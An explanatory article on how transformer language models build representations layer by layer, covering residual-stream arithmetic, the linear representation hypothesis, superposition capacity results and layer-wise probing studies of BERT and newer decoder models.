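# How transformer language models build internal representations layer by layer, and how far the feature checklist describes them

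## How a transformer turns text into vectors, and what the checklist picture claims

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. To make the prediction, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps that all have the same form. The numbers it computes for a particular input are called its activations. Researchers can record all of them but have much more trouble interpreting them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) likens the recordings to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that even such a complete record does not explain the model or let anyone predict how it will respond to a new prompt.

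People often compare how a transformer processes text to filling in a checklist. Early steps fill in simple entries about the text ("this is Spanish", "this is a question"), later steps use those entries to add more, and the model makes its prediction from the completed list. How well the comparison holds depends on what the steps do, so this section describes them first.

### From tokens to a prediction

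A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It might cut the Spanish prompt "¿Dónde está la" ("Where is the …") into the four tokens "¿", "Dónde", "está" and "la". The model stores a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and its first step is to look up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Real models also need some way to mark word order, but this doesn't affect the argument.

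At this stage the vector for "la" is the same as it would be in any other text. "La" is also a French and an Italian word, so you can't tell from its embedding what language the sentence is in, let alone whether it is a question. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a model with no further steps. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

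Anything that depends on context has to come from the layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and both work by addition: they read the vector at a position, compute something from it, and add the result back in. The running total at each position is the residual stream. The update rule for one layer is

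new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This short version hides one detail, which is that the MLP reads the vector after attention has already changed it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, therefore write the rule in two lines. With *x* for the old vector and *m* for the halfway point:

*m* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the vectors at earlier positions)

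*x*_new = *m* + MLP(*m*)

So the MLP can act at once on whatever attention has just brought in.

Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head turns the current vector into a "query" and the vector at each available position into a "key". It scores each key by taking its dot product with the query (multiply the matching numbers, then add up) and dividing by a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, if one head's scores at "la" for the four tokens are 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The head then multiplies each position's vector by a learned matrix, which picks out part of its content, and adds the weighted sum of the results to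 the stream at "la". With these invented numbers, it would copy mostly from "¿", and the vector at "la" would now carry some information about the question mark. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable, because different sets of learned weights determine them.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It contains many neurons, each with an input pattern and an output vector. A neuron takes the dot product of its input pattern with *m*, passes it through a nonlinear function (the simplest kind replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues describe the input patterns as pattern detectors and the MLP as a kind of memory look-up, in which a match with an input pattern retrieves the content of its output vector.

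After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and a competent model should give high probabilities to words like "biblioteca" (library) or "estación" (station). Because the final vector is a sum, each score is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a candidate token's score into contributions from the original embedding, each attention head and each MLP. Most models also rescale the vector before each part uses it. Analysts usually fold this step, called layer normalization, into the neighbouring weights.

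Elhage and colleagues point out that because layers add to the stream, whatever a layer writes stays there until another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. A theory of the vectors also can't assume that each layer receives only what the previous one passes on, since a component in layer 30 can read what layer 2 wrote, or the original embedding. Researchers can measure how strongly two layers connect by multiplying the output weights of the earlier layer by the input weights of the later one.

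The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons write to it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions could already have written to it. A model can work around this limit by superposition, which means storing more features than the vector has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly.

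There is also no reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something by itself. If you rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So if the residual stream holds a checklist, its entries are not the individual numbers. A single neuron inside an MLP is more likely to have a meaning of its own, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

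### A feature as a direction

Researchers usually propose that the checklist's entries are directions. A feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the language of a text. Ferrando and colleagues restrict the word to properties humans could interpret, while Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, apply it to any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a model. A feature has a linear representation if we can read it from a weighted sum of the activations. The weights form a vector that points in some direction, and the sum is the dot product of the activations with that vector.

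Three dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that after some middle layer the activation at "la" is

*h* = (0.4, 2.2, 3.0)

and that the direction for "Spanish" is *s* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the one for "question" is *q* = (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Then

Spanish reading: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 + 0 × 3.0 = 2.0

question reading: −0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 + 0 × 3.0 = 1.0

The first two coordinates of *h* each contribute to both readings, so no single coordinate represents Spanish by itself. The third is free for something else. Two more invented activations show that the readings can vary independently.

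| Text so far | Activation | Spanish reading | Question reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish question | (0.4, 2.2, 3.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish statement | (1.2, 1.6, 3.0) | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| English question | (−0.8, 0.6, 3.0) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The readings do not interfere with each other because *s* and *q* are at right angles, so their dot product is zero. If the question direction were (−0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, the two would no longer be at right angles, and the Spanish statement would give a question reading of 0.56 even though it is not a question. Superposition causes some interference of this kind.

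Writing a feature into a vector uses the same arithmetic. Adding *q* to the vector for the Spanish statement gives (0.4, 2.2, 3.0), the vector for the Spanish question. This raises the question reading by 1 and leaves the Spanish reading unchanged. Lee and colleagues give the general rule that adding α copies of a direction raises its reading by α times the direction's squared length. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, like this one, that a researcher makes to see whether the output changes as predicted.

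The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and two co-authors reported that in the word vectors of an earlier kind of network, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender wherever it occurred. Later results showed that the pattern did not hold consistently. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, which scored 75% on one set of analogies of this type and below 30% on a larger one. They conclude that whether models represent features linearly can be answered only for a particular model, a particular place inside it, a particular feature and a particular body of test data, and that the answer may change if any of these does.

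### Five claims

The checklist is a teaching analogy, and people who use it rarely need to say exactly what it implies. A strict version consists of five claims.

1. List: there is a definite set of features that the model keeps track of.
2. Independence: an observer can read each feature without knowing the others.
3. Single strength: each feature has one value at a given position, either on/off or a graded amount.
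4. Ascent: later entries are more abstract than earlier ones, and the model builds them out of the earlier ones.
5. Use: the model's later computation consults the entries.

These can fail separately. A model might have readable entries but not use half of them, or it might rely heavily on something that no single number captures.

The list claim is probably the hardest of the five to pin down, though it sounds like the safest. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender" inside language models. One looked at whether masculine nouns such as "king" could turn into feminine ones such as "queen"; the other looked at gender bias in whole sentences, such as "I asked the nurse a question". It is not obvious whether the two studies describe one feature or two. If every dataset defines a slightly different feature, the length of the list depends on which datasets researchers use, and it seems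 optimistic to call the list "definite".

Independence and single strength hold in the three-dimensional example because the numbers were chosen to make them hold. How often they hold in a trained model is an empirical question. Lee and colleagues, following the researcher Lewis Smith, distinguish two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version is that *all* the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that *some* are. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can say that any counterexample is not one of the features in question. It also gives the checklist very little support, because the features it leaves out could be the ones that matter. The checklist picture requires something close to the strong version, which can be wrong. Lee and colleagues list several reported counterexamples, including days of the week,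 which some models arrange in a circle.

Ascent combines a claim about construction with a claim about order. An MLP neuron with the input pattern *s* + *q* and a threshold of 2.5 illustrates construction. The dot product is 3.0 for the Spanish question, so the neuron fires with strength 0.5. It is 2.0 for the Spanish statement and 1.0 for the English question, so the neuron stays at zero for both. If the neuron's output vector points in a new direction, the stream gains an entry for "question in Spanish", which the model has built from two simpler ones.

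However, the architecture does not require this process to follow an order of abstraction. The embedding remains available to every layer unless something deletes it, so a late layer can compute a trivial fact about spelling. An early layer can write directly in the direction that favours a particular next word, which the unembedding reads at the end. The design guarantees only that a component cannot depend on the output of later components.

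Researchers have observed some layers using features. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in two language models, analysed a mechanism that suppresses selected items in the context. It found that the models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and that later layers read them from there. Most work on features doesn't attempt to trace both the writing and the reading. However, the study's evidence comes from one mechanism, while the checklist picture claims that later layers use every feature on the list.

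### Pandemonium and the frog's eye

Most of these claims were common in pattern recognition long before anyone applied them to language models. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a machine made up of many simple processes, called demons, working in parallel. The machine has four levels. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons each calculate something about it. Cognitive demons weigh the results, and each produces a "shriek" whose loudness reflects the evidence in its favour. A decision demon at the top picks the loudest shriek.

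Selfridge added the second level to avoid duplicated work. In a simpler version, every cognitive demon did all its own calculations, so he moved the calculations they had in common down to a set of shared subdemons. This gives both ascent and use, because the higher judgements consist only of weighted lower ones. Independence appears as an engineering preference, since he argued that "quasi-independent modules" are easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once. Each demon's shriek also has a single strength, which is its loudness.

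Vision research was reaching similar conclusions about animals at the same time. As a graduate student, Selfridge lived with Jerome Lettvin and Walter Pitts. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They first looked for the stimulus that excited a fibre most, and then for the aspect of that stimulus that caused the response, such that changing everything else made little difference. This is close to a laboratory definition of an independent feature. The fibres fell into four types and responded mostly to the local pattern of light rather than its intensity. This selectivity fits the way a frog feeds. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, quotes the paper's remark that a frog surrounded by food will starve to death if the food does not move.

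In a 2006 conversation with Husbands, published as *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, Selfridge confirmed that the two projects had influenced each other. He was less satisfied with what had become of Pandemonium, saying the idea was "very powerful and people like it, but nobody uses it".

The checklist picture's ancestors have one serious defect as a guide to transformers. In Pandemonium, each demon has its own line to the level above, so anyone who taps the line knows which demon is active, just as Lettvin and colleagues knew which fibre their electrode was touching. The components of a transformer all write into one shared vector, with no labelled lines, and no designer chose the checklist entries. Pandemonium's upper levels are also built to read the lower ones, whereas in a transformer somebody has to show that anything uses a given entry.

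### Formation and use

Research on features often conflates two claims, which Lee and colleagues call formation and use. Formation concerns the path from the text to the activations. A feature has formed at a given layer if some weighted sum of the activations there, plus a constant, predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance, over a stated range of inputs. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the feature from the activations. A model uses the representation, on the path from the activations to the output, if a specified intervention on it produces the corresponding change in the model's behavior.

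The change in output has to correspond to the entry that was changed, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output somehow. If the model uses its question entry, then turning that entry off should make it continue the text as a statement, still in Spanish.

A model can form a feature without using it, as the vectors from the worked example show. Suppose that every component after the middle layer, including the unembedding, reads the stream only through the Spanish direction and the third coordinate. A probe on *h* = (0.4, 2.2, 3.0) still gets a question reading of 1.0 and tells questions from statements without error. Subtracting *q* leaves (1.2, 1.6, 3.0), which reduces the question reading to zero but keeps the Spanish reading at 2.0 and the third coordinate at 3.0. Since the later components read nothing else, every output probability stays the same (leaving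 layer normalization aside).

The case is artificial, but a real model could easily get into the same state, because information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. Suppose an attention head in layer 5 relies on the question entry and no later component reads it. The entry may then stay in the stream until the last layer. A probe at layer 20 would find it, but an intervention there would have no effect. The model does use the feature in layer 5, but the probe's success at layer 20 is not evidence that the model does anything with it there. A claim that a model uses a feature therefore needs to specify where, as does a claim that the model forms one.

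Interventions are the better test of whether a model uses information, though they can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one part, yet could alter its knowledge of the concept by editing a different part. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model stores the information in the edited place. Researchers have also deactivated one component and found that others changed their behaviour to take over its function, which they call emergent self-repair. So when removing an entry leaves the output unchanged, the model may not have used the entry, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

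## How many features one vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. A list of everything that could matter about a text would be much longer, since it would include every language, famous person and kind of question. The checklist picture therefore depends partly on how many features can share one vector while later layers can still distinguish them.

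### The linear representation hypothesis

A single counterexample refutes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions), but no number of counterexamples refutes the weak version (some are). Lee and colleagues add two reasons why supporting evidence doesn't settle the matter. First, success with one feature is little evidence of success with the next, and there is no end of features to try. Second, language models go out of date, and a newer model may organise its activations differently, whereas physicists can keep gathering evidence about the same universe.

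Their remedy is to tie every claim to one model, one location *l* inside it, one feature *f* and one body of test data, as in their definition of formation. In symbols, the model represents *f* linearly at *l* if there are some weights *W* and a constant *b* for which

average loss between *W* · *h*(*x*) + *b* and *f*(*x*) ≤ ε

where *h*(*x*) is the activation at *l* for the text *x*, *f*(*x*) is the feature's true value, the loss is a rule for scoring errors, and ε is the tolerance. For the feature "question", the loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that a tolerance of 0.05 means 95% accuracy. "Layer 16 of this model separates questions from statements with 95% accuracy on Spanish newspaper text" is a claim that a single experiment could refute. The drawback is that each such claim covers one entry, and no number of them adds up to a complete list.

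### The arithmetic of overlap

Superposition gets around the limit of 4,096 by giving up exact right angles. To see how much this costs, suppose that every feature has a random direction, made of 4,096 numbers that are each +1/64 or −1/64 by the toss of a coin. The squares add up to 4,096 × 1/4,096 = 1, so each direction has length 1. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of 4,096 terms, each +1/4,096 or −1/4,096. Most of them cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is

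√4,096 × 1/4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

So two random directions are almost at right angles. Suppose 25 features are active in a text, each with strength 1. The activation is the sum of their 25 directions. If a later layer reads a feature that is *not* in the text, it gets the sum of 25 small overlaps with random signs, each typically about 1/64 in size. That sum is typically about √25 × 1/64 = 5/64, or 0.08. A feature that is in the text gives a reading of 1, plus or minus about 0.08, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates the two cases.

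The noise grows with the square root of the number of active features. The length of the list doesn't affect the noise on a single readout, but a longer list gives more chances for a rare large error. For a list of a million features and a threshold of 0.5, the normal distribution gives roughly these figures:

| Active features | Typical noise on a readout | Absent features that read as present |
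|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost certainly none |
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 400 | 0.31 | 55,000 |

With 100 active features, false entries outnumber true ones by almost seven to one. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes nearly all the false entries, but also about five of the 100 true ones. A list in superposition can therefore be very long if only a small part of it applies to any one text.

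This also weakens the independence claim, because each reading depends a little on which other features are present. Whether that matters depends on how many of them are present.

### Toy models

Random directions show that such an arrangement is possible. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training would produce one. They invented a list of features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability (its sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network multiplied this list by a matrix to compress it into a shorter vector. To rebuild the list, the network multiplied the vector by the transpose of the same matrix, added a constant for each feature, and replaced negative results with zero (a step known as a ReLU). The training penalty was the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the researchers had assigned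 it.

In the simplest case, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were never zero, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A comparison network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, at any sparsity.

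The opposite-direction pairs show why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which two on/off features are stored in one dimension as the first minus the second. A value of 1 means that the first is on, −1 means that the second is on, and 0 means that neither is. The ReLU lets the network read the first feature from positive values and the second from negative values. The code fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to 0. If each is independently on 5% of the time, this happens once in 400 cases, and the ReLU readout captures about 95% of the variance in each feature. The best linear readout captures 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe could therefore do badly on a feature that the network can recover well.

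Shi and colleagues also describe three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only one is active, a ReLU readout recovers it perfectly. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero. A checklist with every box ticked then produces the same vector as a blank one, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt. In a larger experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and measured how many dimensions the network used per stored feature. This number stayed at 1 and then at 1/2, the value for opposite pairs, over a wide range of sparsity. They thought some of this geometry was probably specific to the toy model, and said of their results in general that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

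The experiment's results also may not carry over to language models, because the researchers chose the features in advance and trained the network to rebuild every one. Next-token prediction only requires a language model to keep whatever helps it predict, in any form, and the training loss has no term for a missing feature.

Evidence of superposition in full-sized models is less direct. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Liu and co-authors, who treated every token in the vocabulary as a feature and argued that the loss should fall in proportion to one over the vector's width, raised to a power of about 1. They measured a power of 0.91 ± 0.04 in open-weight language models. This fits the theory quite well, but they analyzed only the unembedding matrix, not the intermediate layers. Successful probes don't establish superposition either because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model could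 store every feature as a direction and still have fewer features than dimensions, so it wouldn't need superposition.

### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that linear representation and linear accessibility are separate properties. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with some fixed vector recovers the value. The vector that reads a feature can point in a different direction from the one that stores it. *Toy Models of Superposition* treats the two properties as one, so that the next layer can easily pick out any feature stored as a direction.

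In the earlier example, "Spanish" had the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "question" had the overlapping direction (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so a Spanish statement gave a false question reading of 0.56. Apart from rounding, reading with (−0.83, 0.63, 0) instead gives zero for the statement, because this vector is at right angles to "Spanish", and still gives the correct value for questions. Garg and colleagues prove that feature directions can be nearly parallel and still be readable this way if the vectors can be long enough. So a small angle between two features doesn't show that the model confuses them. But once there are more features than dimensions, no choice of reading vectors can cancel all the interference.

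Their main result concerns the width *d* that a vector needs in order to hold *m* features when at most *k* are active at once. Up to constants that depend on the permitted error ε:

- a width of *k*² log *m* is enough for linear reading;
- linear reading needs a width of at least (*k*²/log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*);
- if the reader can use any method, a width of *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough.

The third line is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its method searches for the solution with the smallest total strength, which takes much more computation than a single dot product.

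Since the number of features, *m*, appears only inside a logarithm, it can grow exponentially with the width. The required width grows much faster with the number of features active at once. Doubling that number requires roughly four times the width under linear reading, and about twice the width when the reading need not be linear. Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the linear reader, as a layer of a neural network does, hardly changes the lower bound on the width.

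These bounds rest on strong assumptions. The activation must be exactly a sum of feature directions, and every feature value must lie between −1 and 1. The reading must be accurate to within ε for every feature and every combination of up to *k* active features, including combinations that no text would ever produce. The lower bound also requires ε to be large enough, above about 0.28 for a million features with 25 active.

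Requiring a guarantee for every combination of features greatly reduces how many can be active at once. By Garg and colleagues' formula for random directions, there is a 99% chance that no two of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by more than about 0.126. In the worst case, all the overlaps with active features have this size and the same sign, so an error below 0.5 is guaranteed only for up to three active features. In the table above, 50 active features seemed to cause little trouble because the table describes a typical combination rather than the worst one. Real text probably lies between the two, because its features are far from independent. Training could either separate features that often occur together or let them share a direction.

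*The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that such counts depend heavily on the definition of success. Under its criteria, the logarithm of the number of features can reach about *d*/(2*ck*), where *c* depends on the criterion and the threshold, so activity reduces capacity less than it does under the rules of Garg and colleagues. But for a layer that detects combinations of features, placing the threshold midway rather than at a better value reduces the capacity to its fourth root, for example from a trillion features to a thousand. Quoting any single number as the capacity of a layer would therefore be unwise.

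### Room for a list is not a list

These results give the checklist picture some support, because they show that a few thousand dimensions can hold hundreds of thousands of features, provided that few are active at a time. But the results concern the best arrangement a designer could choose. They don't show that training finds it, or that a trained model's activations consist of separate features at all.

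Garg and colleagues note that the next layer can take only as many linear readings of a vector as it has neurons, however many features the vector holds. They infer that layers must do more than pick out features one at a time.

The ascent claim requires a model to build new entries out of old ones, which also takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a comparison by Adler and Shavit for features of the form "A and B", such as "Spanish and question". Storing *N* of these, when few are active, takes a width that grows only with log *N*. Computing them takes a width of at least about √(*N* log *N*) if the network has a fixed number of layers, stores each weight with limited precision, and must be adjustable to any assignment of the combinations to its outputs. A network that has to compute only one particular set may need less. The exponential figures for storage therefore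 do not apply to a model that must compute its entries.

Another result in their survey makes it harder to infer a checklist from successful readings. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable one-layer network with random weights, given enough width, makes every "A and B" combination approximately readable. A researcher who knew how to look would find all the combinations, even though the network is untrained and nothing uses them.

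### Why training might produce directions

Elhage and colleagues suggest that representing features as directions suits the way networks compute. An MLP neuron already writes a graded amount in a fixed direction. The next layer can read this amount in one step, whereas a more complicated code might take several layers to decode. They also expect networks to learn more efficiently from limited data if each feature has its own direction, because what a network learns about a feature in one context can carry over to others. These arguments are sensible, but they concern convenience and don't rule out other codes.

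A more mathematical argument starts from the model's output. Let *h* be the vector after the last layer, and let *u*(queen) and *u*(king) be the vectors that the unembedding uses to score those two words. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the same total, which cancels when we compare two words:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king))

The difference between the two word vectors is therefore a direction, and the reading along it equals the log-odds of "queen" against "king". A reading of 2 means "queen" is about 7.4 times as likely as "king".

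This equation holds for any two words, even in an untrained model, so it doesn't establish that gender has one direction. For that, the difference between "queen" and "king" would have to line up with the difference between "woman" and "man", and with the differences between many other such pairs. Lee and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with the formal account of such shared directions, and Jiang and colleagues with an analysis of how softmax and cross-entropy encourage linear structure. Cross-entropy is the usual training penalty, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability.

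The training text may also matter. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map could turn a model's activation for a subject into its activation for a related object. The map tended to work for relations whose two sides often appear together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, and to fail for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that the model could recall both kinds of fact well, so linearity seems to depend on something besides whether the model has learned the fact. It is still unclear whether frequency is the cause. Another proposal is that networks use directions because information stored that way takes little computation to retrieve, but this is largely speculation.

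### The proofs and the experiments concern different layers

The log-odds argument applies only to the vector that the unembedding takes as input. At layer 15 of a 28-layer model, thirteen more layers of attention and MLPs lie between the activation and the word scores, so the log-odds are not a dot product with that activation and the derivation fails at its first step. Lee and colleagues object to the common practice of citing the last-layer proofs to support claims about earlier layers.

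In the experiments reviewed, probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers, and so does steering, which means adding a feature's direction to change what the model writes. Both become less effective towards the last layer. Probes for the time and place that a text refers to stop improving about halfway through the layers. One study of a 28-layer model found that probes and steering for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness were most effective at layer 15. By contrast, researchers have most often reported non-linear arrangements, such as spirals for numbers, in the last layer.

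The two sets of results don't contradict each other. The theory predicts that contrasts between possible next words should be directions at the end of the model. It doesn't cover the sentiment of a film review, which the model may no longer need once it has selected a word. But there is no comparable proof for the middle layers, where most of the checklist would have to be. Skean and colleagues have proposed reasons why middle layers often give better representations in general, but according to Lee and colleagues, nobody has yet explained why those representations should be more linear there.

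## Classifiers trained on each layer

The proofs about directions cover only the last layer, so researchers have to measure what the earlier layers contain. They usually do this by training a separate classifier, called a probe, on each layer and comparing the scores. Much of what people say about "early", "middle" and "late" layers comes from these comparisons.

### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layers a model separates questions from statements. She collects 2,000 sentences and labels each one 1 (question) or 0 (statement). She runs the model on each sentence and saves the activation vector at one position, such as the last token, after one layer. Without changing the model, she fits a classifier to 1,600 of the saved vectors and measures its accuracy on the other 400. She repeats this for each of the remaining layers.

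For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

P(question) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation, *w* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. Take the invented vectors from the first section and a probe with *w* = (−4.8, 3.6, 0) and *b* = −3. For the Spanish question, (0.4, 2.2, 3.0), the sum inside the brackets is 3 and the probability is 0.95. For the Spanish statement, (1.2, 1.6, 3.0), the sum is −3 and the probability is 0.05. These weights are six times the question direction, so fitting a linear probe amounts to searching for a direction.

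When a property has many possible values, a probe can learn them all at once. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, do this with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*

Each row of *X* is the activation for one word, and the matching row of *Y* has a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. To classify a new word, the probe multiplies the word's activation by *W* and picks the class with the highest score.

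The held-out sentences are essential because, with 4,096 numbers per activation and only 1,600 training sentences, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The curve tracks how easy a property is to read at that position. Attention can raise the curve by bringing in information from other positions. An MLP can't add any information about the prompt, but it can make a property readable by a weighted sum when it wasn't before. The peak is therefore not necessarily the layer where the model computed the property.

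### The pipeline in BERT

The best-known result of this kind concerns BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in missing words, so unlike the models described so far, it can use the words on both sides of a position. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic label in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

Their probes were cumulative. The probe for layer 5 could draw on layers 0 to 5, where layer 0 is the embeddings, and the researchers recorded how much each extra layer improved the score. Calling that improvement Δ(*l*), they computed an "expected layer" for each task:

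expected layer = sum of *l* × Δ(*l*) ÷ sum of Δ(*l*)

For example, if a score rises from 70% at layer 0 to 80%, 85% and 90% at layers 1, 2 and 3, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5) / 20 = 1.75.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom), and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Engineers used to build language software as a pipeline of separate programs in much the same order, hence the paper's title. The ascent claim would also predict this order.

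However, layer 0 was enough to get 89% of the part-of-speech tags right, so later layers could add little for most words. On many tasks the biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them.

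Individual sentences often departed from this order as well. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on a 12-layer BERT first labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 they had identified it as the thing being smoked, and Tenney and colleagues report that its label changed from place to organisation (the sports team) over layers 3 to 7. The word's role in the sentence, supposedly the higher-level fact, was therefore readable before the correct label. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model used the role to revise the label, which fits the timing, but the probes can't confirm it.

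Later work weakened the evidence for even the average order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, pointed out that tasks differ in how much text a label depends on. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 4 when the words are close together and 6 when they are far apart, and that names of people and places have an expected layer of 5 when the span is short and 7 when it is long. Dependencies come first in both the short and the long cases. But if the dependency data contain only distant pairs and the name data contain only short spans, a researcher would compare 6 with 5 and wrongly conclude that names come first.

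My numbers are invented, but Slobodkin and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in BERT by comparing dependencies that spanned nine tokens or more with names that spanned three to five. By varying the mix of lengths for each of seven tasks, they could obtain 196 different orders of the tasks. The data therefore rule out most of the 5,040 possible orders, but a ranking that changes with the choice of test sentences at least partly reflects those sentences.

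Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different methods. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found part-of-speech information spread over more layers than the position of the peak suggests. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence with a probe that also accounted for token positions, training rounds and random seeds. They concluded that the evidence did not conclusively support separate layers for surface form, grammar and meaning, and that depth alone was probably the wrong way to explain BERT's structure.

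### Depth curves in newer models

Most current language models are decoders, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in six languages, including BERT and a range of decoders. They trained classifiers to identify each word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense, plural and so on). The classifiers could identify inflection at every depth, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 in English. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, where it went from 0.95 to 0.25.

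So a simple grammatical entry can remain detectable from the first layer to the last while the identity of the word becomes harder to detect. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the probes had to choose among far more dictionary words than inflections and made most of their errors on rare words.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, tested the ascent claim more directly by varying how many things a probe has to relate to one another. He used a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and 28 layers:

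- For single items, the model read texts like "An apple", and the probes predicted 20 properties of 300 objects, such as whether the object is edible. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7.
- For relations between two items, the texts included "A church and organ", and the probes predicted whether people rate the two as related. Other versions asked how likely an object is to be found in a scene, or whether an animal would eat a food. The peaks fell in layers 8 to 12.
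- For analogies between four items, the probes had to tell "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" from a version with the last two words swapped. Both halves of the faulty version still contain a related pair, so the mistake shows up only when the halves are compared. The peak was in layers 10 to 15.

This is the clearest support for ascent from probes of a recent model, though the last two ranges overlap. The order differs from the textbook one, in which grammar comes before meaning. Bogdan mentions in a footnote that past, present and future tense were easiest to tell apart in layers 3 to 5, about where the meaning of single objects was easiest to read, whereas simple and perfect tenses became steadily easier to tell apart until layer 14. He considered his grammar results inconclusive.

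He then appended about 100 words of unrelated filler to each text and read the activation at the last filler word. The probes still did considerably better than chance, but their accuracy peaked in deeper layers than before. Adding filler doesn't make the question of whether a church and an organ are related any more abstract. Together with the BERT results on length, this suggests that the amount of text the model has combined may be what increases with depth, and that abstraction often increases too because abstract properties tend to depend on more words.

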